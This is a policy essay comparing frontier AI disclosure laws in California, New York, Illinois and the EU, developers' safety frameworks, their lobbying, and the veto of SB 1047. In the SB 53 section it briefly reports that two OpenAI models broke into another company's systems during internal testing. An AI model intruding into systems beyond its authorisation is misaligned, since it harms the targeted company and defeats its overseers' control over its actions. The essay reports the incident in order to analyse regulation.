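When a developer redacts a trade secret from its published framework, the public loses access to it in every jurisdiction, but a regulator may still be entitled to the full text. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework that the company maintains for the EU. The AI Office in Brussels can read the unredacted version, which is not available to Californians.

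Without a law of their own, Americans still get the documents that companies publish under the European Code, but not the confidential reports or an authority that can punish a company for breaking its word to them. This limits an argument that some American campaigners found attractive in July 2025, when *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a newsletter item, suggested that similar American legislation might no longer be a priority for AI safety because frontier companies were very likely to comply with the Code.

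### Filings, incident reports and audits

A confidential filing gives the opposite result. Suppose a company needs one hour to adapt its quarterly risk summary for another state and send it there. Sending it to all 49 other states would take 196 hours a year. Withholding it from them takes no time, so D is zero and the company files only where the law requires it.

Incident reports stay local for the same reason, and differences between the rules can leave one government much better informed than another. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, compares the reporting deadlines. If thieves copied a developer's model weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office if it had signed the European Code, but California's law would not require a report.

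The work behind an incident report is harder to confine to one jurisdiction than the report itself. OpenAI describes a single incident response plan, under which its staff detect and investigate a problem, then check which laws require the company to report it. A reporting duty in one jurisdiction can therefore improve how a company looks for incidents everywhere, even if it reports them to only one authority.

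Companies would like some filings to satisfy more than one jurisdiction. In an August letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not go that far. It accepts only a federal standard in place of its incident-reporting rule, and a developer must first file a declaration to use one, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A developer that then violates the federal standard also violates state law. A report to Brussels does not satisfy the reporting rules of any of the three states.

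The effects of Illinois's yearly audit are only partly confined to the state. The unredacted material stays with the auditor, but the auditor examines a framework that the company uses nationwide, and readers in other states can see the published results for free.

### Safeguards in and around the model

How far a framework's safeguards reach depends on where they sit in the product. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes three kinds of safeguard for its Grok models. The company trains the models to decline harmful requests, gives them standing instructions in a "system prompt" that users do not write, and filters their inputs and outputs.

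A safeguard added through training changes the model itself, so confining it to one state would require a second model, as Frazier argues about training runs. Switching instructions and filters on and off by location would cost a company much less. But the company would gain little, since a filter against requests for help with biological weapons is nearly useless if users can get around it by pretending to be in Nevada. Where xAI plans to vary access, it does so by customer, reserving some functions for vetted partners and government agencies.

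Safety tests are also hard to confine to one jurisdiction, because the results apply to the model wherever the company sells it. Kodama and Chen note that signatories of the European Code must engage independent outside evaluators for a new frontier model, unless it is as safe as an earlier one, and that the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access. California only requires developers to describe any outside evaluation. If a developer delays a release for tests that Europe requires, Californians get a tested model too. Similarly, Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that developers of general-purpose models might meet some European requirements by default, so that other companies could build compliant products on those models.

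### What six developers publish

None of the six largest American developers appears to have written separate frameworks for California and Europe. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, keep separate documents, but they do so to distinguish what the law requires from what they have chosen to do.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the document would also serve for "other regulatory requirements", and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain as a voluntary policy. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single document designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. OpenAI said in its announcement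 that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

A company can confine a promise to one market without writing a second document, as OpenAI's text shows. The company promises to update its report on a model if it has reason to think the grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. It makes its American company responsible for complying with California's law and its Irish subsidiary responsible for the European Code. The commitment is public, but not everyone can have it enforced, as with Facebook's privacy settings in 2018.

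The other four developers each use one framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, tentatively welcomed the company's decision not to write a separate compliance document. The researcher thought such documents were unnecessary at Anthropic and OpenAI too.

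Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to a first round of tests on any model that falls under the EU's AI Act, California's law or New York's RAISE Act. Because the European computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, European law in practice determines which models Microsoft tests. The company also included the RAISE Act almost a year before it was due to take effect. This is some of the best evidence of de facto spread, although a mid-sized model that Microsoft never offered in Europe would not be covered.

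Meta refused to sign the European Code. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that parts of the Code went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen explain that a company outside the Code must show its compliance in some other way and may receive more requests for information, so Meta may disclose more to Brussels in private. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company replaced its framework with a more rigorous one in April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta will publish a report with each frontier release and, as appropriate, send authorities a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

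xAI agreed to sign only the European Code's chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with California's law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) uses the Code's vocabulary instead. It is dated 30 June, about a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

The Code covers harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, but the state laws do not. This difference makes it possible to trace European requirements through these documents.

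| Developer | Framework | Separate voluntary policy | Covers harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Yes | Not in the company's outline of it |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | No | Yes |
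| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | No | Not among its three risk areas |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | No | Yes, but absent in December 2025 |

xAI provides the strongest evidence that the EU's Code of Practice influences what companies disclose in California. When it rewrote its Californian text, it added coverage of manipulation and credited the Code's terminology in a footnote. Meta's omission of manipulation is consistent with that influence, because Meta never signed the Code. Anthropic's omission is evidence against it, because Anthropic did sign, though it may cover the subject in papers that only the AI Office receives. Coverage can also be shallow, as with OpenAI, which calls its work on manipulation exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand.

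A shared document can also carry a European duty into American law. OpenAI promises in its framework not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risks unless it adds safeguards that reduce them enough. The Code calls for that step, but SB 53 does not. However, the same document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, which requires the company to follow it, so California's attorney general could try to enforce the promise. No court has ruled on this, and OpenAI decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

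### What changed in January 2026

These companies had already published frameworks, and the law mainly changed what happens if they break one. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it was the company's first model rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

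The accusation doesn't establish a breach, but a few months earlier it would have been a complaint about broken promises rather than an allegation of unlawful conduct. It also shows why a company might want a narrower legal document. A company that breaks a promise made only in a voluntary policy can more easily argue that it followed the framework the law requires.

Anthropic changed its voluntary policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's reason was that it would fall behind less careful competitors, and nothing in the paper suggests that the law prompted the decision. The revised policy also left out nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations, all of which appear in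 the company's outline of its compliance framework. On these subjects, the legal document now covers more than the voluntary policy, which Anthropic had presented as the place for best practices that could go beyond the law.

In the same revision, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund think the contents look broadly consistent with the summaries that SB 53 requires developers to send to the state in confidence. If so, Anthropic has chosen to publish roughly what it must give the state, contrary to the prediction that such information stays local. But Anthropic decides what to redact, and an outside party reviews the redactions only if they are significant and the model is capable enough to do the work of large, top-tier research teams.

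### Products withheld from Europe

A company can also divide its markets by withholding a product from one of them. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and iPhone users there got them the following spring. A month after Apple's announcement, Meta said it would withhold from the EU its upcoming models that handle images as well as text, and its Llama 3.2 licence then barred EU-based companies from using those models.

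These cases show that AI companies can treat Europe differently and will give up sales there for months. But they are poor evidence about disclosure, because all three began before the EU's duties for frontier models applied, and the disputes were about privacy, competition or legal uncertainty.

A developer is also unlikely to delay a European launch for long over disclosure alone. If it expected to earn €1.2 billion a year from European customers, it would lose €100 million for every month it waited. The highest estimate of the yearly cost of a comparable American reporting rule was under $1 million per company. A delay would make more sense if the company needed time for outside tests or feared that the AI Office would reject its judgement of the risks.

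Blocking customers in California would be even less useful. Mayer Brown describes SB 53 as requiring a developer to post its report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, and does not limit this to third parties in California. A San Francisco company that released a model everywhere except California would apparently still have to post the report.

### Whether one text becomes a thin text

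Someone who doubts the California effect could accept all this and reply that companies publish one document everywhere because it commits them to so little. Companies do have an incentive to write such a document. They can cover another subject by adding a few paragraphs, but a precise promise exposes them to penalties in every jurisdiction that punishes broken promises. That exposure grows as more governments enforce the same text. Companies are therefore likely to cover every subject the strictest rule requires and promise as little as possible on each.

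The two versions of xAI's framework are the best evidence for this objection. In the December 2025 version, the company named its tests and set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The June 2026 version contains no named tests or numerical limits.

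Suppose xAI put 1,000 restricted questions to a new model and it answered 60 of them. Under the December text, anyone who saw the result could show that the model had failed the company's own condition. Under the June text, xAI would weigh the evidence and decide whether the risk was acceptable. xAI says in the June text that it will "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it doesn't define any tiers. The same words appear in OpenAI's framework, where they refer to detailed tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Either xAI copied OpenAI's text or both companies drew on a common source.

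The June version is weaker in some ways but stronger in others. The December limits were easy to check but not very demanding, since a model could lie in 49% of the MASK cases and still pass. In June xAI added a full risk assessment at least once a year and widened its security goals to cover state-sponsored attackers as well as thieves without state backing. It may also have moved the numerical limits into a confidential version for the AI Office, where the regulator could still see them but the public could not.

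Other companies' documents grew more substantial. Google DeepMind introduced thresholds that trigger safeguards before a risk becomes severe, and raised its security standard against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Meta promised to disclose known problems that could make its safety tests misleading. But according to the GovAI post, Google's framework does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute found similar gaps across the industry. Some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

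The objection is therefore too strong, since several companies publish more than they have to. But good evidence supports the narrower objection that companies have been more willing to lengthen their frameworks than to add promises that an outsider could catch them breaking.

### Evidence that would settle it

The next test comes on 1 January 2027, when New York's requirement for a more detailed framework takes effect. If developers respond by expanding the single framework they publish for all readers, one state's demanding publication rule will have raised the standard everywhere. If they add only a short supplement for New York, that would suggest they can limit published disclosures, as well as filings, to one state. If the documents hardly change and New York's regulator accepts them, frameworks with little detail will have satisfied the strictest American rule.

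The AI Office could resolve the uncertainty about xAI by comparing the confidential European frameworks with the public ones and publishing a list of the kinds of commitment that appear only in the confidential versions. If the list included numerical limits, that would mean companies still make precise promises but no longer make them in public.

It would also help to know whether a developer that had to report a theft of model weights to EU authorities voluntarily reported it to California authorities too.

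## Why large AI developers support disclosure laws

Siegmann and Anderljung expected that companies already complying with a strict rule might lobby for it elsewhere, so that their competitors would face the same costs. OpenAI has since backed frontier disclosure laws in several states, and Anthropic endorsed California's before it passed. Some critics suspect the largest developers of wanting to hold back their competitors. The companies say they want consistent rules and that the risks are growing. Their motives affect how far the rules will spread, because a company that mainly wants uniformity may stop supporting state laws once Congress offers a single, weaker federal law.

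### How a company can profit from a costly rule

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market. Raising rivals' costs requires no such loss. Rivals with higher costs produce less, the market price goes up, and the company can profit even if every rival survives. The paper gives the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

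The strategy is profitable if the market price rises by more than the company's own average cost. Suppose a company sells 10 million subscriptions a month at $20 each and spends $15 on each one, for a profit of $50 million. A new rule adds $1 to its cost per subscription and $4 to its smaller rivals' cost. If the price rises to $23, the company makes $7 on each subscription, and its profit grows to $70 million. But if customers cancel readily when prices rise, the price may reach only $20.50. The company then makes $4.50 on each subscription, and its profit falls to $45 million.

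The classic case is *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1965, in which the partners in a coal company alleged that the miners' union and certain large operators had conspired to monopolise the industry. Salop and Scheffman cite the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for smaller companies than for the large operators, which had more machinery and relied less on labour. The conspiracy was only an allegation, so the case illustrates the strategy but doesn't prove that anyone used it.

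Disclosure costs, unlike miners' wages, hardly grow with sales. A developer writes one safety framework whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Hviid and Olczak (2015) point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that most compliance costs are fixed in this way. A higher fixed cost gives a rival no reason to raise its price, so the company that lobbied for the rule gains only if a rival leaves the market or never enters it.

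Hviid and Olczak show that a company can profit from a rule that costs it as much as it costs its rival, if the cost is high enough to drive the rival out. Suppose two identical companies each earn $4 million a year, and either would earn $9 million if it had the market to itself. A rule that costs each of them $4 million leaves the rival with no profit and no reason to stay. Once the rival has gone, the remaining company earns $5 million after paying for compliance, $1 million more than before. If the rule costs each company only $1 million, both stay and earn $3 million each, so both are worse off.

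### Anthropic's support for SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company would have preferred a federal law but thought AI was advancing too fast to wait for one. It praised the bill for replacing SB 1047's technical mandates with disclosure, and for exempting start-ups and smaller companies. It also wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and safeguards than the bill required, and regulators to have the power to update the rules.

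Three days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named Anthropic as the only frontier developer among the bill's supporters, which also included labour, civil society and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it, though the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments.

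### OpenAI's changes of position

OpenAI's position has changed much more than Anthropic's. It opposed SB 1047 in a 2024 letter, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for protection from state rules on frontier models. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed a federal partnership that developers could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participants would share what they learned about risks and receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. He cited SB 1047 as an example of such a rule, although Newsom had already vetoed it.

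According to the submission, state legislatures had 781 AI bills before them that year. It argued that state laws helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Axios (2025) observed the same week that leading AI companies had gone from asking for regulation and warning of dangers to talking about growth and the race with China.

In August, after the Senate had voted down the moratorium on state AI laws, OpenAI asked California to accept European or federal commitments as compliance with the state's own rules. In the letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) presented this as a chance for California to create "a national model for states to follow". He also wanted the state to exempt smaller developers, and warned against an AI version of the California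 Environmental Quality Act, which requires environmental reviews of new projects.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) called the letter a turnaround and linked it to the moratorium's defeat. It also reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Code before agreeing to sign it. If so, OpenAI was asking California to accept a code that it had tried to weaken and would have to follow anyway.

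OpenAI later called its approach "reverse federalism". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) explained in July that states could create a de facto national standard by passing laws that mirror one another. Congress could then turn that standard into federal law. Although OpenAI calls the standard "de facto", states would adopt it by statute, so it would spread de jure, with a company encouraging states to copy each other's laws.

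The standard would have three parts: a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. Lehane credited California with the disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding audits. He warned that undisciplined additions would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws. He also thought states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI therefore encourages states to copy a shared text but discourages them from adding much to it.

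OpenAI supported SB 315 in Illinois, including its yearly audit. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*, Anthropic backed a competing bill there. Both companies therefore wanted Illinois to regulate them but disagreed about which bill it should pass.

OpenAI set out the federal half of the plan in a June 2026 blueprint, which proposed that Congress write the main state rules into federal law and then preempt the states. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the most capable models before release, but it could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined the blueprint provision by provision and found that it specified preemption far more fully than the tests and definitions on which the other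 duties depended. If Congress enacted preemption first, the state laws could disappear before the federal system was ready to replace them.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a month after two of its models broke into another company's systems during internal testing. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the break-in had not triggered the law's reporting duty and that no major developer had previously asked for changes to the law.

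OpenAI now counts SB 53 among the laws it has supported. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025. Its support is therefore good evidence only of what it wants now, not of what it wanted while legislators were writing the bill.

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said that voluntary commitments were no longer enough because AI was beginning to speed up its own development. He wanted the rules to cover a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups and researchers working far from the frontier. In the same post, OpenAI endorsed four California bills awaiting Newsom's decision, including one on standards for AI auditors. It said it had reconsidered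 its position on some of them because AI capabilities had recently jumped. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had offered the federal government voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state rules.

### Meta, Google, xAI and Andreessen Horowitz

The other large developers have done less to promote state disclosure laws. CCIA, a trade group that lobbies for Meta and Google among others, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, though a trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one member wants. Google has shown some interest in wider rules, since Lehane wrote in July 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just published ideas for an international framework.

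Meta has been more resistant in Europe, where it refused to sign the Code of Practice. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter but sued Colorado over its algorithmic discrimination law. The lawsuit is not evidence that xAI objects to disclosure, because the Colorado law regulates automated decisions about people rather than catastrophic risk.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues that some state AI laws place unconstitutional burdens on interstate commerce. Few of the young companies it invests in are likely to have the $500 million in revenue that triggers the main duties of the frontier laws, so those duties probably don't put them at a disadvantage to established companies. The firm's opposition makes more sense as a response to state AI laws in general, or to the possibility that legislators will later narrow the exemptions, than as a response to the present cost of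 disclosure.

### Campaign money on both sides

The companies and their leaders also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. By February, technology leaders including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, had given it $50 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz then gave another $25 million, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported in April.

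Leading the Future backs candidates from both parties who want a "national framework" for AI. NOTUS calls "national framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. The group and two affiliated super PACs have raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million, according to Citation Needed.

The opposing network, Public First, has similar resources. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, announced in June that it had raised $80 million, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that $40 million came from Anthropic. Public First Action supports state AI legislation and opposes federal attempts to freeze it "without adequate federal safeguards". Meta funds separate groups. The news aggregator Particle News reports that Meta contributed $45 million to one group and $65 million to others, but these figures may overlap and are less reliable than the other totals,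 which come from federal filings.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on this race, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $13 million supporting Bores. On these figures, more AI money was spent for him than against him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June.

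Leading the Future did badly in the general election. Its biggest bet, in South Carolina, failed, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. These results are weak evidence of what voters think about disclosure laws, since the groups' advertisements were mostly about other subjects, such as immigration and health care.

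OpenAI promotes state laws, while its president, Brockman, donates to a campaign to override them. Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's request for mandatory federal rules explains this apparent contradiction. Matching state laws and a preemptive federal law would both give the company a single set of rules, and it would try to influence the text of either. But Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are less direct evidence of OpenAI's aims than Anthropic's corporate contribution is of Anthropic's.

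### What each motive predicts

Five motives could explain why a large developer supports a disclosure law. A company may have several at once, but they predict different conduct.

| Motive | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Burdening rivals | Support duties that cost its competitors more than itself, and oppose exemptions for them |
| Codifying its own practice | Support duties it already meets, and resist new ones |
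| Heading off stricter rules | Support a mild law when a stricter one looks likely, and ask for a ceiling |
| Winning uniformity | Support matching laws or one federal law, and resist additions by single states |
| Concern about risk | Support costly limits on itself, even when they are politically inconvenient |

The wish to burden rivals explains the existing laws poorly. Start-ups below the $500 million revenue threshold escape the main duties, and both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted start-ups to be spared. The competitors that bear those duties are other large companies, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The highest cost estimate for a comparable federal reporting rule was under $1 million a year per company. No developer of that size would leave the market over such a cost, so the exclusion that Hviid and Olczak describe would not happen.

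In its August 2025 letter, OpenAI proposed that California excuse companies that had signed the European Code from the state's rules. That would have exempted OpenAI but left Meta, which had refused to sign, subject to the rules. But OpenAI also proposed excusing any developer that made a safety agreement with a federal agency, and Meta could have sought one.

The motive is a better fit for OpenAI's later request to strengthen SB 53, because monitoring models throughout training is much more expensive than publishing a framework. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would benefit if the law made competitors accept the same costs. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, although he thought the protections might also be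 necessary. The new duties would keep out start-ups only if California applied them to smaller companies or the start-ups grew past the threshold.

One reason Anthropic gave for endorsing SB 53 was that the bill codified existing practice. A California State Senate press release similarly said, on behalf of the bill's author, that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary safety commitments. Existing practice helps explain why a company that already published a framework could accept SB 53, but it doesn't explain which companies supported the bill. OpenAI and Google also had frameworks in 2025, yet the Assembly committee listed neither as a supporter.

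The prediction that companies would resist new duties was also partly wrong. OpenAI backed Illinois's audit requirement, and Anthropic asked for more detailed disclosure than SB 53 required. Anthropic had a competitive reason to make its own practice compulsory, because a law would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by cutting back their safety and disclosure programmes. Its position is compatible with both commercial interest and concern about risk, since a careful company would want less careful ones to follow the same rule.

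Large AI developers may support disclosure laws to head off stricter rules. The timing of OpenAI's changes in position in 2025 supports this explanation. The company asked for preemption when Washington seemed ready to grant it, then asked California for a lenient form of compliance after the moratorium failed. OpenAI also warned about "policy creep" and proposed that federal law preempt the states once Congress has adopted their rules. Acting on either the warning or the proposal would limit how strict state law could become.

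A wish to avoid tougher rules explains OpenAI's conduct in 2026 less well. Illinois's law is the strictest of the three, and a company with only that motive had little reason to endorse yearly audits unless it expected even stricter rules. OpenAI may have expected them from the competing bill that Anthropic backed, if that bill would have demanded more of developers. Drafts of the Illinois bills and records of OpenAI's meetings with legislators would help show whether it was strengthening a weak proposal or replacing a stronger one. The motive better explains the August request to strengthen SB 53. By then OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and legislators were likely to respond whether or not OpenAI made proposals.

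The desire for uniform rules best explains OpenAI's record from March 2025 to July 2026. The company sought federal preemption, then recognition of European and federal commitments in California, then matching state laws, and finally a federal law based on those state laws. The proposals' demands on developers ranged from voluntary cooperation to compulsory audits, but each proposal would have reduced the number of different rules OpenAI had to follow.

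A desire for uniform rules became a weaker explanation for OpenAI's support in August, when the company asked California alone to add monitoring duties. That would create a new difference between California's law and those of New York and Illinois. In September OpenAI wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place" and endorsed four more California bills. If OpenAI wanted only uniformity, it would have asked all three states for the same amendment or waited for Congress.

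Anthropic gives uniformity a lower priority. It also prefers federal law to a patchwork of state laws, but it funds a group that opposes preemption unless Congress provides adequate safeguards. If Congress offered a national rule with no disclosure duty, Anthropic would have to defend the state laws to be consistent with its stated position, while a company that cared mainly about uniformity could accept the offer.

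**Concern about risk** fits Anthropic's record better than OpenAI's. Anthropic supported SB 53 while the federal government and much of the industry opposed state regulation, and later spent $40 million on a campaign to protect such laws. In June 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed. OpenAI's blueprint gave the government no such power. A company that wanted only to look responsible could have proposed what OpenAI did and kept control of its own releases.

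Commercial interest could still explain some of this support. Anthropic markets itself partly on safety, so rules that draw attention to safety may bring it customers. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution may reassure investors.

OpenAI's support for regulation grew as its models became more capable, and it cites those capabilities as its reason. This is consistent with new evidence having changed its mind about the danger. But the same events also damaged its reputation and made regulation more likely, so their timing doesn't show whether OpenAI was concerned about risk or protecting itself. Its September post went further than the blueprint by calling for shared standards on when developers should slow down or stop. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had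 to accept a law under which someone else makes that decision. Anthropic's proposal would hurt it most if the government blocked one of its own models.

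## How California weakened its own proposal between 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing dangerous models. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less of developers. Vogel's and Bradford's theories assume a large market that keeps strict rules. California is a hard test of that assumption because many of the companies it tried to regulate are based there.

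### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or federal bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train.

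Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against cyberattacks, and the ability to shut the whole system down if the model proved dangerous, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The bill text from the California Legislature prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also prohibited the developer from using such a model internally, except to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law.

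Each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in 2024 that audits begin in 2028, but the later text moved the start to 1 January 2026. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model.

Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. Critics worried that this would lead to surveillance and force competitors to share business information, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer.

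The bill also created liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled critical harm. If a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

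The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### Warnings that companies would leave

The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z lobbied against the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it, which Wiener called "very odd".

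OpenAI (2024) objected to SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, warning that the bill would slow innovation and that "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" would leave California for better prospects. The company did not say that it would leave. It spent most of the letter arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because the technology affects national security and competition with China.

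OpenAI also quoted an earlier letter from Zoe Lofgren (2024), a Californian and the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. She cited Meta's decision to withhold its newest models from Europe as an example. Most of her other objections were about the bill's merits. She wrote that the science of testing models was too immature to support legal duties, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off.

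Business groups made broader predictions. CCIA (2024) told Newsom that the bill would drive investment to other technology hubs and reduce state revenue. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised a consultancy's forecast that substantial parts of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, this forecast could not be tested. The R Street Institute complained in *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that some of the bill's mandates went further than the EU's AI Act.

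Wiener called the warning about departures a "tired argument". He said the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it was based (Fortune, 2024). He was right that moving offices would not have freed a developer from the bill, but his answer doesn't fully address CCIA's point, since investors might still avoid a state they think is hostile to AI.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

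Newsom (2024) attributed the veto mainly to the bill's design. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It also applied whether or not people would use a system in a high-risk setting, so even the most basic functions of a large system would face strict standards. He also said that a law should rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

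Competitiveness takes up much less of the message. Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, said the bill might curtail innovation, and warned against "unnecessarily thwarting" the technology's promise. He did not mention companies or engineers leaving. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with people who said California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

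The veto message is therefore good evidence that Newsom wanted people to see the veto as a decision about the bill's design. It is weaker evidence of his motives, because a governor who gave in to a threat would have little reason to say so.

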